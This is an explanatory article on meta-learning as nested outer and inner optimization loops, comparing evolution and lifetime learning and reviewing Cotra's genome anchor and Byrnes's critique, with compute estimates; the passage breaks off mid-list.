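# Evolution and lifetime learning as outer and inner optimization loops

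## How evolution and learning form two nested searches

Evolution and learning both fit animals to their surroundings, but at very different speeds. Evolution changes genomes over many generations, because genomes whose carriers leave more offspring become more common. Learning changes an individual's brain during its lifetime. Learning is nested within evolution. A genome guides the development of a brain, the brain learns, and natural selection acts on how well the resulting animal survives and reproduces. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) describes an outer "evolution" loop that runs over generations and an inner "learning" loop that runs within an individual's life.

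Machine learning has the same arrangement in meta-learning, where one optimization process produces a system that itself learns. The outer loop slowly changes a learner's starting state or learning rule and evaluates each change by how well the learner then learns. The inner loop is the learning that a single learner does with the starting state or rule set by the outer loop.

People who forecast or build AI are interested in the parallel because the human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, and both loops helped produce it. They disagree about which part of an AI system corresponds to the genome.

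### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes numbers through many simple units with weighted connections between them. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the strengths of those connections. Zador counts N thresholds and N² connection strengths in a fully connected network of N neurons, so connection strengths make up nearly all the parameters when N is large.

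Training needs a loss, a score of how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Training is slow if the rate is too small, and each step overshoots the target if it is too large.

A hyperparameter is a setting that affects training but that training doesn't change, such as the learning rate or the parameters' starting values. The architecture, meaning which units connect to which, also stays fixed during an ordinary training run. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures how much computation a training run took, regardless of hardware speed.

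### The two loops as one formula

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual division of labour: the inner loop fits parameters to the examples of one task, and the outer loop fits hyperparameters over a set of tasks. To write this down, let $g$ stand for everything the outer loop may set. For a given task $i$, the inner loop starts from weights that depend on $g$ and updates them $T$ times:

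$$w_0 = \text{start}(g), \qquad w_t = \text{update}_g(w_{t-1},\ \text{training data of task } i), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

The outer loop then looks for the $g$ that gives the lowest average loss over $N$ tasks once the inner loop has finished:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i\big(w_T^{(i)}(g)\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on examples of task $i$ that the inner loop did not train on, so the outer loop selects for learning that carries over to new cases. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) uses essentially this form, with a sum in place of the average. They point out that $g$ can be just the starting weights or can include the step size. It can even include the weights of a second neural network that computes the update, in which case the outer loop is searching for a learning rule.

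The inner loop depends on $g$ but cannot change it while training, which *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) calls a leader-follower asymmetry. Similarly, what an animal learns is not encoded in the genes it passes on. Learning can still affect which genes spread by changing which animals survive.

One could define the inner problem as training until the loss can fall no further. Franceschi and colleagues prove that stopping after $T$ steps approximates that ideal as $T$ grows, under conditions that include a single best solution to the inner problem. They add that the shortened version is a reasonable problem in its own right. It is surely the relevant one for animals, because they have a limited time to learn.

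The timing of the outer loop's score also matters. The formula above scores performance only at the end of training. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, argues that evolution scores the whole course of learning, because a young animal can die of a failure at any point along the way. In his simple model of child mortality, the logarithm of the chance of surviving childhood is the sum of such scores for every moment of it, so early competence counts as well as final skill. Zador makes the same point with two imaginary species that reach equal ability as adults. One performs at 98% of that level at birth and outcompetes the other, which starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest.

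Grimmer cautions that the inner loop only requires a learner to apply some update rule to incoming data. The learner need not be minimizing any loss that someone could write down, so the formula fits a brain even if the brain's learning doesn't reduce any single quantity.

The formula also leaves open how the outer loop searches. Evolution tries variants and keeps those that leave more offspring. A programmer can often do better by computing how the final loss would change with each component of $g$, a quantity that Franceschi and colleagues call the hypergradient. They say random search can handle a few dozen hyperparameters and model-based methods a few hundred, whereas gradients let the outer loop tune about as many numbers as the inner loop does. Grimmer derives that the path of a Darwinian lineage is formally equivalent to a noisy climb along the gradient of log-fitness. The two searches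 are alike in direction but don't necessarily require the same resources, since a lineage finds its direction by letting carriers of different genes live and die.

### A worked example and its cost

For example, a learner might have one weight, $w$, and two tasks. Task A has the loss $(w-4)^2$ and task B the loss $(w-6)^2$, so the ideal weights are 4 and 6. Each task uses the same loss for training and scoring, to keep the arithmetic short. The inner loop runs two steps of gradient descent, and the outer loop chooses a starting weight and a learning rate.

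If the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.4, the slope on task A is 2 × (0 − 4) = −8, so the first step raises the weight to 3.2. The slope there is −1.6, so the second step raises the weight to 3.84, where the loss is about 0.03. Repeating this for other settings gives the following results.

| Starting weight | Learning rate | Final loss, task A | Final loss, task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
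| 0 | 0.1 | 6.55 | 14.75 | 10.65 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 33.18 | 74.65 | 53.91 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

An outer loop restricted to these four candidates picks a start of 0 with a learning rate of 0.4. The candidate in the last row also does well, despite a learning rate of only 0.1, because its starting weight of 5 lies between the two tasks' ideal weights. On a new task whose ideal weight is 20, however, it ends with a loss of about 92, while the candidate that starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.4 ends at 0.64. The starting weight of 5 encodes information about past tasks, which stops helping when the tasks change.

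But a learning rule also carries assumptions, so a rule found by the outer loop is only as general as the tasks used in the search. On a steeper loss such as $3(w-4)^2$, for example, the learning rate of 0.4 overshoots by more at every step.

Filling in the table took eight complete runs of the inner loop (four candidates on two tasks), each two steps long, or sixteen steps in all. One complete run of the inner loop, scored so that the outer loop can select or adjust, is an outer-loop evaluation. In general:

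$$\text{total compute} = \text{number of outer-loop evaluations} \times \text{compute per evaluation}$$

This count of operations leaves out the outer loop's own bookkeeping, which usually takes little computation, and the simulation of the learner's environment, which may take a lot. It also doesn't measure calendar time. Many evaluations can run in parallel, just as the animals of one generation live at the same time, but the generations have to run in sequence.

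The total computation in a nested search is the number of evaluations multiplied by the computation each one takes, so it grows very quickly. If judging a learner takes a year of experience, each evaluation requires a year of the learner's computation. The amount of computation used to train a brain therefore differs enormously depending on whether "training" means one childhood or all the childhoods before it. The size of the difference depends on how many evaluations one thinks evolution needed.

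Ajeya Cotra put numbers on that choice in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the funder Open Philanthropy. The report estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her median estimates run from about 10²⁸ FLOP, if training resembles one human lifetime, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, if it resembles the whole of evolution since the first neurons. A 2022 summary by the research organization Epoch AI notes that there is no obvious single answer to how much compute "trained" the human brain. Cotra's central date of about 2050 now looks too late, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to her low estimate of progress in algorithms and little to the biological comparisons.

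### Why a genome cannot list a brain's connections

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another.

Zador calculates how much information a complete list of the brain's connections would require. With about 10¹¹ neurons, specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A list of 10¹⁴ connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. At 10¹⁵ connections, the ratio rises to about 6 million. These figures leave out the strength of each connection, and the genome must also encode the rest of the body.

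The gap remains under much more generous assumptions. *Lost in translation* calculates that even one bit per synapse, which could record little more than whether a connection is on or off, would total about 10¹⁴ bits, more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and find a shortfall of five to six orders of magnitude.

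This limit does not apply to small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a full grid of which neuron connects to which needs about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold around 200 million bits. Worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring, which is what we would expect if their genes specified each connection. The human genome is only about thirty times longer than the worm's, but the human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons.

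So a human genome must hold rules for growing a brain. Short rules can wire very large networks. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues describe richer rules in which growing nerve fibres find their destinations by chemical markers on the surfaces of other cells, and development can also repeat the same local circuit many times. A rule may even specify a goal instead of a layout. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game.

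The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but its size does not determine how much of an adult's ability is innate. A compact rule might produce a great deal of useful structure before any experience, or it might produce mainly a good learner. The genome's small size also complicates the comparison with AI, because a network's parameters could correspond to either synapses or the contents of the genome. A brain-sized model needs hundreds of trillions of parameters if they resemble synapses, but fewer than a billion might be enough if they resemble the contents of the genome, which is what evolution searched over.

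### Four candidates for the genome's counterpart

Cotra's genome anchor, one of the hypotheses in her report, uses the smaller number. It treats the genome as the trained parameters of a model and each lifetime as one long training episode. Gradient descent then plays the role of evolution, and the model learns during an episode through its own internal workings. She reasons that evolution only had to search the space of compact genomes, which is far smaller than the space of possible brains.

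Grimmer compares one training run, as engineers now do it, to one lifetime. People choose the architecture, how to set the initial weights and a hand-written update rule, and the network learns from there. In this comparison, the program that researchers write corresponds to the genome, and the slow outer loop is their work revising it between runs.

Zador compares training a network to evolution as well as to lifetime learning, because a network that starts from random weights has to extract from its data both what evolution stored in the genome and what an animal learns from experience. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". If his argument is extended to language models, pretraining, the long first stage of training on broad data, supplies part of what a genome provides. A lifetime then corresponds to later training or to in-context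 learning, in which a trained model uses material in its input to improve at a task without changing its weights. Zador also notes that engineers who reuse a trained network usually pass on most or all of its connections, whereas animals pass on only what the genome can encode.

The computer scientist Jeff Clune wants to automate the outer loop. He uses the term "AI-generating algorithm" for a system that produces general AI by searching for architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. The output of this search corresponds to the genome. The search has to reproduce what evolution did, but it may use quite different methods.

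Much of the disagreement is about whether a long run of gradient descent is the outer loop or the inner loop. It is the outer loop in the first and third rows below and the inner loop in the other two.

| Counterpart of the genome | Outer loop (evolution) | Inner loop (a lifetime) | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained parameters of a model whose episodes are lifetimes | Gradient descent on those parameters | The model's own learning within one episode | Cotra's genome anchor |
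| The architecture, learning rule and hyperparameters that people write | Human research and engineering | One training run | Grimmer's description of standard practice |
| Part of what pretraining produces | Pretraining, which also covers some of what animals learn in life | In-context learning or further training | Zador's "supervised evolution", extended to language models |
| The output of an automated search | A program that searches over architectures, learning algorithms and environments | The training of each candidate | Clune's AI-generating algorithms, which Grimmer discusses |

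## The genome as the parameter count of a trained model

In Cotra's genome anchor, gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and each long training episode corresponds to a lifetime. To imitate evolution's search over compact genomes, AI researchers would write a fixed program that expands a small set of parameters into a very large model. Gradient descent would then adjust those parameters based on how well the model performed over each episode.

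The best argument for the hypothesis is that larger networks generally need more training examples, because they have more parameters to set. A brain-sized system with only 750 million adjustable numbers might therefore need far fewer examples than one with hundreds of trillions. The human brain shows that a genome of that length can be enough to build a general intelligence. Researchers might also search more efficiently than evolution did. Epoch AI describes the genome anchor as similar in structure to an evolutionary search, with gradients greatly reducing the computation required.

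### A small set of parameters and a large model

Cotra's genome anchor assumes an enormous model, so it doesn't imply that an ordinary model with under a billion parameters could transform the economy. Her model runs at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. Her central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she multiplies that by ten to allow for the quality of AI architectures in 2020.

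In an ordinary network, each parameter is used in roughly 1 to 100 operations per input. Cotra expects a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per subjective second. An ordinary network with 750 million parameters would therefore perform at most about 7.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, more than 10,000 times too few.

The table compares the genome anchor with such a network and with her long-horizon neural network hypothesis. That hypothesis also involves a brain-sized model and long training episodes, but the model has the usual ratio of computation to parameters.

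| | Genome anchor | Long-horizon neural network | Ordinary network with 750 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁸ |
| FLOP per subjective second | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁷ to 7.5 × 10¹¹ |
| FLOP per parameter per subjective second | 13 million | About 30 | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| Length of one data point | 1 to 32 subjective years | 12 subjective days to 32 subjective years | As little as 1 subjective second |

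A program can do a lot of computation with few learned parameters. Cotra's example is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Its designers left some parameters unset, such as how much a safe king matters compared with an advantage in the centre, and the system set them by analysing thousands of master games. Most of Deep Blue's computation went into a search procedure that people had programmed. The genome anchor also needs a fixed program, but that program would have to do the job of embryonic development.

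### Cotra's argument for meta-learning

Cotra considers an evolution-like search because she doubts that a hand-written learning rule would be good enough. To speed up economic growth tenfold, a model would have to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, or accelerate research so much that another new technology transformed the economy within a few years. Workers pick up new skills on the job, and researchers deal with ideas that are new to everyone. Either way, the model would need to learn things that its training data didn't fully cover. She concludes that it would probably have to learn roughly as efficiently as a person does.

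The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Models trained this way use far more experience than people do. Professional players of the video games StarCraft and Dota train for a few years. DeepMind trained its StarCraft system, AlphaStar, on 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI trained its Dota system on 7,000 years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in training, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. In 2020 Cotra still judged GPT-3 much less useful than a person in virtually every language-based job.

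She suggested that people learn faster because they can reason about what a piece of information implies, whereas SGD applies the same kind of update to every example. Because researchers had used SGD for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, she thought they were unlikely to write a learning rule as good as a person's soon.

Meta-learning offers a way around this. SGD would be the outer loop, and it could be slow and wasteful as long as it eventually found a model whose own internal learning was fast. Cotra thinks human learning arose in much the same way. Bees, mice and crows can learn skills that were no use to their ancestors, and dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or find bombs. She thinks this makes it likely that evolution selected for the ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, improving the brain's architecture, its attention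 and motivation, and the rules by which synapses change.

A transformative model may not have to learn like a person. Cotra herself thinks that models trained only on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service and some routine coding. Many such models together might transform the economy if people handled whatever the models couldn't learn.

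The comparison between SGD and people is also somewhat unfair because, as she notes, babies may be born with a rough grasp of faces, physics and the structure of language, while a network has to learn these from data. Some of those 3,000 years of reading may have gone into learning what babies start with. If so, the figures exaggerate how inefficient SGD is at learning one more skill.

### Effective horizon length

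The amount of compute needed for meta-learning depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of this as the average amount of data, measured in subjective seconds, that a model must process before one can tell, with a chosen degree of confidence, whether a small change has made it better or worse. An AI's "time horizon" usually means something different, the length of the tasks it can complete.

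For a model that predicts the next word, the horizon can be about a second, because the model gets feedback on each word immediately. For a model that handles customer service calls, the horizon might be as long as a call, but Cotra guesses it would be much shorter, since a good reply usually depends on what the customer has just said.

The ability to learn takes longer to judge because a mutation that makes an animal a better learner may bring no benefit until the animal has had time to learn something useful. Cotra estimates that generations lasted several months or years over the relevant part of evolutionary history, so she uses that as the default horizon for meta-learning. For the genome anchor, she uses a range of 1 to 32 subjective years. Epoch AI explains that the genome anchor only makes sense with long horizons because feedback about a genome's fitness is sparse. The neural network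 hypothesis, by contrast, has short-, medium- and long-horizon versions.

Training in real time would take far too long, so Cotra imagines a model living through a few subjective years in perhaps a few hours, with human contact in only a tiny part of its experience. In one version, many copies of the model compete and cooperate in simulated environments where slightly more intelligent copies do better, as she thinks slightly more intelligent people did in human prehistory. OpenAI had already run a very small experiment like this, in which teams of agents played hide-and-seek and developed strategies that nobody had taught them. A model could also spend subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel and receive a score at the end.

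She also gives several reasons why researchers might get by with much shorter horizons:

- People can reward an action for its expected long-term results without waiting to see them, just as adults praise children for brushing their teeth.
- Researchers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning, then train the model to reproduce the conclusion directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in essentially this way.
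- Skills that a model learns on short problems may carry over to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic on small numbers could apply them to very large numbers.
- Behaviour that plays out over a long time may be simple, in which case the model needs few long examples to learn it.

OpenAI's Dota system played at a high level with a horizon of only about 2 minutes, although a game typically takes about 20 minutes by Cotra's estimate. It was very strong in fast combat, which made up for its mediocre strategy.

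Training would probably involve skills with many different horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. If 99% of data points last one second and 1% last a year, the average is still about 3.7 days. Cotra also considered a mixture that starts with one-second data points and moves to horizons ten times longer at each stage. The effective horizon is about 15 minutes if each stage takes 80% of the remaining data, and 4.4 years if each takes 20%. She was very uncertain which kind of mixture was right, and thought different intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement over AI timelines among people she had talked to.

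### Calculating the training compute

Cotra's formula for training compute is:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the model's FLOP per subjective second, $H$ is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and $P$ is the number of parameters. $K$ and $\alpha$ determine how many data points training requires for a given number of parameters. Each data point lasts one effective horizon. For the genome anchor, a data point is one simulated lifetime, which is one outer-loop evaluation. The formula therefore multiplies the compute per evaluation, $F \times H$, by the number of evaluations, $K P^{\alpha}$.

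Cotra spreads probability evenly on a log scale from 1 to 32 subjective years, with a midpoint of about 5.5 years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, simulating one lifetime takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For the number of lifetimes, one can borrow the values that she uses in a worked example about video games, $K$ = 1,700 and $\alpha$ = 0.8:

$$1{,}700 \times (7.5 \times 10^{8})^{0.8} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{10}$$

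$$10^{16} \times (1.7 \times 10^{8}) \times (2.1 \times 10^{10}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{34} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra's own median for the genome anchor is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, roughly a twelfth of this. It corresponds to about 1.8 billion lifetimes, or a little over two per parameter, compared with nearly thirty in the calculation above. She used probability distributions for the uncertain quantities, including $K$ and $\alpha$, and the median of such a calculation need not equal the product of single representative values. A factor of twelve is also small compared with her uncertainty about the parameter count, which she allows to be about a thousand times higher or lower.

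Even the lower figure implies about ten billion subjective years of experience. The genome anchor still requires much less compute than the long-horizon neural network hypothesis, which has a median of about 10³⁸ FLOP. The difference comes entirely from the parameter count, since both models run at the same speed and the genome anchor's typical horizon is longer. The genome anchor has 400,000 times fewer parameters, which reduces the number of data points about 30,000-fold when $\alpha$ is 0.8.

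The exact size of the genome matters much less than the horizon length. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and Cotra says a more careful estimate would account for this. But if only a tenth of it were relevant, the compute would fall by a factor of about six, which is less than the difference between the two ends of the horizon range. A far more important question is whether a model of this kind can work with only a genome's worth of parameters.

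### Two interpretations of the hypothesis

Taken literally, the genome anchor implies that researchers with 2020 methods could, within two to five years of trying, design an architecture in which about 750 million parameters define a transformative model. Cotra is quite skeptical of this, mainly because nobody knows how to write the fixed program. Programmers build few assumptions about how a brain works into an ordinary neural network and leave nearly everything to training. If they cut its parameters by a factor of hundreds of thousands, they would have to do much of the design themselves. They would need to understand how the genome guides the brain's development, or invent something equally effective without that understanding.

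She adds that such an architecture would have been useful long before anyone could build a brain-sized model. If researchers could easily get good results in language or games with so few parameters for the amount of computation, they would already have done so to save on training. They hadn't, which suggests that it is difficult.

Even with the right program, SGD might not find good values for the parameters. When a small set of numbers controls the growth of a huge system, changing one of them could affect the whole system in complicated ways. Cotra points out that there is very little evidence about how SGD performs on parameters like these. Researchers might need many more data points per parameter than for ordinary networks, or they might be unable to use gradients at all. In that case, the genome anchor would lose its main advantage over evolution.

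Cotra finds a looser interpretation more plausible. In this interpretation, the model is an ordinary neural network with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the genome only indicates how much of its training has to use long episodes. Whatever evolution learned from whole lifetimes of feedback had to fit into the genome, so there might be relatively little to learn over such long horizons, even if what there is to learn is crucial. The model could learn everything else from short-horizon data, for example by predicting text.

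The compute estimate hardly changes under this interpretation. Cotra's median estimate for training a brain-sized network entirely on short horizons is about 10³¹ FLOP, so the long episodes, at about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, would still account for nearly all of the total.

However, this interpretation also assumes that if the genome holds little information, a huge network could acquire that information from equally few examples. That doesn't follow, because evolution could only try solutions that fit into a genome, while SGD would be adjusting hundreds of trillions of parameters. Many settings of those parameters might do well on a few billion training episodes without producing a good general learner. Cotra herself remains somewhat skeptical, and she doesn't consider the genome a much better guide than other ways of estimating how much long-horizon training a model needs.

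### The video game test

Cotra's other reason for doubt is that meta-learning had achieved little by 2020. She argues that if a genome's worth of parameters were enough, someone should already have trained a model that learns complicated new skills quickly, such as one that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can.

People usually need several hours to become good at a new game, and she sets the effective horizon at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. Solid evidence shows that mice can learn complex behaviour, but the evidence for smaller animals is less clear. She therefore assumes that the model has to be larger than a bee's brain but can be smaller than a mouse's. The model runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, a tenth of her estimate for a mouse, and has at least 3 billion parameters.

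For an ordinary neural network of this size, the formula gives:

$$3{,}600 \times 10^{11} \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra reports the same total, but the formula in her report has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count and would give about 4 × 10²⁶. She assumes that a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, which she calls optimistic for 2020. At that price, the training would cost about 200 million dollars, more than anyone had spent on a model that learns video games.

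Under the genome anchor, the same project looks cheap. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so the model would have about 750 million parameters. Cotra assumes one data point per parameter and estimates a cost of $2.25 million, although her inputs multiply to about $2.7 million. Large AI companies could easily have afforded this, and researchers had made various attempts at meta-learning.

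But when she wrote the report in July 2020, no one had strongly demonstrated a model learning something that would take a person more than a few minutes to learn. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, but a person could do most of these tasks from the description alone. She took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor, under either interpretation.

The test is weaker than the two prices suggest, because Cotra calculates the number of data points differently in each case. She uses 1,700 × $P^{0.8}$ for the ordinary network but one data point per parameter for the genome anchor. If she used 1,700 × $P^{0.8}$ for both, the costs would be about 230 million and 77 million dollars. The ratio would be about three to one whatever the value of $K$, because 3 billion parameters is only four times as many as 750 million.

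The two hypotheses describe quite similar models at this scale. A model with 750 million parameters that runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second performs about 130 operations per parameter per second, which is within the normal range for neural networks. If training it would have cost 77 million dollars, the lack of success by 2020 is only weak evidence against the genome anchor. But if training needs far fewer data points than that estimate assumes, an ordinary network should also have been fairly cheap to train, and the lack of success is evidence against both hypotheses.

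The genome anchor becomes really distinctive only for much larger models, which nobody could afford to train this way. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar games, but this improvement supports the genome anchor only if models with few parameters and cheap training could have achieved it.

### Its weight in the forecast

Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%. This is her probability that the least compute that could train a transformative model with 2020 methods is roughly what the anchor predicts. She gave 65% to the three neural network hypotheses together. The other 25% covers the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor and the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough.

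Ajeya Cotra's overall forecast doesn't depend much on the genome anchor. The anchor's median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP lies between her medians for short-horizon and medium-horizon neural networks, 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁴, which have a combined weight of 50%. By 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten, she had brought her expected date for transformative AI forward to 2040. That date also depends on hardware prices, spending and progress in algorithms, so the change doesn't necessarily mean she revised her view of the genome anchor.

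## The genome as a learning algorithm that people write

In 2020, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, objected to the genome anchor in comments on Cotra's draft. He prefers the comparison that Grimmer also makes, in which one training run corresponds to a lifetime and the code engineers write corresponds to the genome.

### One lifetime as one training run

Byrnes's argument depends on the claim that nearly all of the information in an adult mind comes from a single lifetime of learning. The genome sets a relatively small number of adjustable features in advance, and the brain then adjusts an enormous number of synapses over about a billion seconds. Similarly, a machine learning run adjusts a large number of weights while a few hyperparameters stay fixed. Engineers sometimes change the hyperparameters and train again.

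| Biology | Byrnes's counterpart | Counterpart in the genome anchor |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | One full training run | One episode within a training run |
| The genome | Hyperparameters and the code of the learning algorithm | The model's trained parameters |
| An adult's synapses | The model's trained parameters | The model's internal state during an episode |
| Many lifetimes | Several training runs, with revisions in between | One training run |

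He thinks the genome anchor confuses lifetimes with episodes and hyperparameters with weights. An episode in machine learning is usually a short test, such as one play of an Atari game, whereas a lifetime is a long computation that involves a great deal of learning. People can often understand hyperparameters and adjust them by hand, which is very different from running gradient descent on millions of weights. He says the genome anchor would make sense if people learned nothing during their lives, because everything an adult brain could do would then have to come from the genome.

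Byrnes also considered whether the genome anchor could work with a recurrent network. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one moment to the next. Its weights could correspond to the genome and its hidden state to the synapses. But he pointed out that commonly used recurrent networks have more weights than hidden-state values, so the state can't hold far more information than the weights do.

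In the simplest recurrent network, *n* units hold *n* values and connect to each other through *n*² weights, so a network with 1,000 units has 1,000 values in its hidden state and a million weights. The brain has the opposite proportions, with at least 10¹⁴ synapses and a genome of 750 million bytes. A simple recurrent network with a hidden value for each synapse would need at least 10²⁸ weights. Reusing the same weights in many places would reduce that number, but someone would have to work out how to build a brain that way. That design would be the fixed program that Cotra doubts researchers could write soon.

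Byrnes doesn't claim that his mapping is exact. He thinks the truth lies between a comparison that ignores instincts and one that ignores learning, but much closer to the one that ignores instincts. He also thinks the brain's algorithms are quite different from those in use today.

### Why Byrnes expects people to do the design

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) developed these comments into a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI). His alternative, which he calls the "genome = code" analogy, compares the genome to a repository containing all the code for training and running an agent that plays Pac-Man. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training the agent, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained agent.

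He is arguing against a specific forecast, in which three things are true:

- People run an automated search that finds another algorithm.
- The search does most of the real design work, so the programmers don't understand how the resulting algorithm learns.
- The resulting algorithm is an AGI by itself and no longer needs the search.

Byrnes would accept any two of these. He expects engineers to use automated searches to choose things like the learning rate or the number of layers, since trying many settings is sometimes the easiest way to find what works. But he doesn't think such a search will invent the learning algorithm.

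Some of Byrnes's evidence is historical. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't use an evolutionary process to design their aircraft. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms directly. One commenter replied that machine learning is unlike aviation because it already relies on massive automated search, and that trained models have improved enormously with little change in the algorithms that train them. Byrnes agreed that the historical comparison has limits, though he thought inventions such as the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, were important changes.

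He argues more convincingly that automated design works well for algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second, but it has to capture details like the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but they work by fairly simple principles, such as that something you have seen before is likely to appear again.

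The time each evaluation takes also limits how much an outer loop can discover. If each candidate has to learn about the world from scratch, Byrnes expects one evaluation to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. The outer loop would then get only dozens of bits of information within a reasonable time, which is enough to adjust some settings but probably not to design a new kind of learner. Engineers could save time by passing knowledge from one version to the next, but they would first have to design the data structure that holds it, and that design would determine much of how the learner works.

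This argument depends heavily on how long each evaluation takes. Cotra imagines models living through subjective years in a few hours, and a company could test many candidates in parallel. An outer loop would get much more information under those conditions but would also need far more compute.

Byrnes adds that an algorithm found by automated search would probably run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, so if it has to sort a list, it must imitate sorting with matrix multiplication. A programmer who knew the algorithm needed sorting would write ordinary code for it, which Byrnes thinks could make the program run orders of magnitude faster. A commenter who, like Byrnes, had not measured the slowdown expected it to be much less than tenfold, because researchers can choose architectures that suit their hardware.

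### When an automated search might do the design

Byrnes says the comparison with evolution might hold if training produced a model that already understood the world well and could keep adding to its knowledge without further changes to its weights. He says GPT-3 had at least part of this, and he calls this case probably the weakest point in his argument.

He doubts that it will happen, because the two abilities compete during training. A model that has to answer questions about a biology textbook can either learn the material by reading the book or know it beforehand. The more it already knows, the less training pushes it to become a good learner. Evolution didn't have this problem because a genome can hold very little of what an adult knows about the world, so people have to learn the rest.

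Developers would also need to solve the central problem of building AGI twice, once with a training rule that people wrote and once with a learning process inside the model that nobody understood. Byrnes thinks it would be easier to keep the training rule running while people used the model.

Several commenters thought GPT-3 was already a counterexample to Byrnes's claim. It could read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it, which seems to fit his description of a learning algorithm, and nobody had written that ability by hand. Byrnes replied that this was not the right kind of learning for AGI, partly because GPT-3 could only take in a limited amount of text at once. That limit has since risen greatly, so this part of his reply is weaker now than in 2021.

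Another commenter mentioned a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects earlier predictions using later ones. Byrnes answered that the search had supplied only a loss function, which he calculated contained at most 104 bits of information. Running the result would still take thousands of lines of human-written code, and the researchers had deliberately included temporal-difference learning among the options.

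The genome holds about 6 billion bits, but much of it has nothing to do with learning, so the more important number is how many bits a brain-like learner would need. Byrnes guesses that hundreds or low thousands of bits, not millions, would specify how the regions of the neocortex connect and how their settings differ. Engineers could get these bits from neuroanatomy, trial and error, or a modest automated search. Byrnes says he doesn't really know the number, and if it is in the millions, his case for human design is much weaker.

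He also accepts that people might be unable to design the algorithm. In a later discussion, he said that if AGI needed a "nightmarishly-complicated" learning algorithm, an automated search would have to find it. The algorithm it found might be nothing like the brain's, and its compute requirements would be harder to predict.

### The compute in one human lifetime

The nearest hypothesis to Byrnes's mapping in Cotra's report is the lifetime anchor. It multiplies her estimate of the brain's speed by the billion seconds, or about 32 years, that a person takes to go from infancy to peak productivity:

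$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is only about ten times the compute that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. At Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, it would cost about $10 million.

She thought a real training run would need considerably more, for four reasons:

- Existing models already train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.
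- A larger model costs more to run and also needs more data, so making it ten times larger raises the training compute about a hundredfold.
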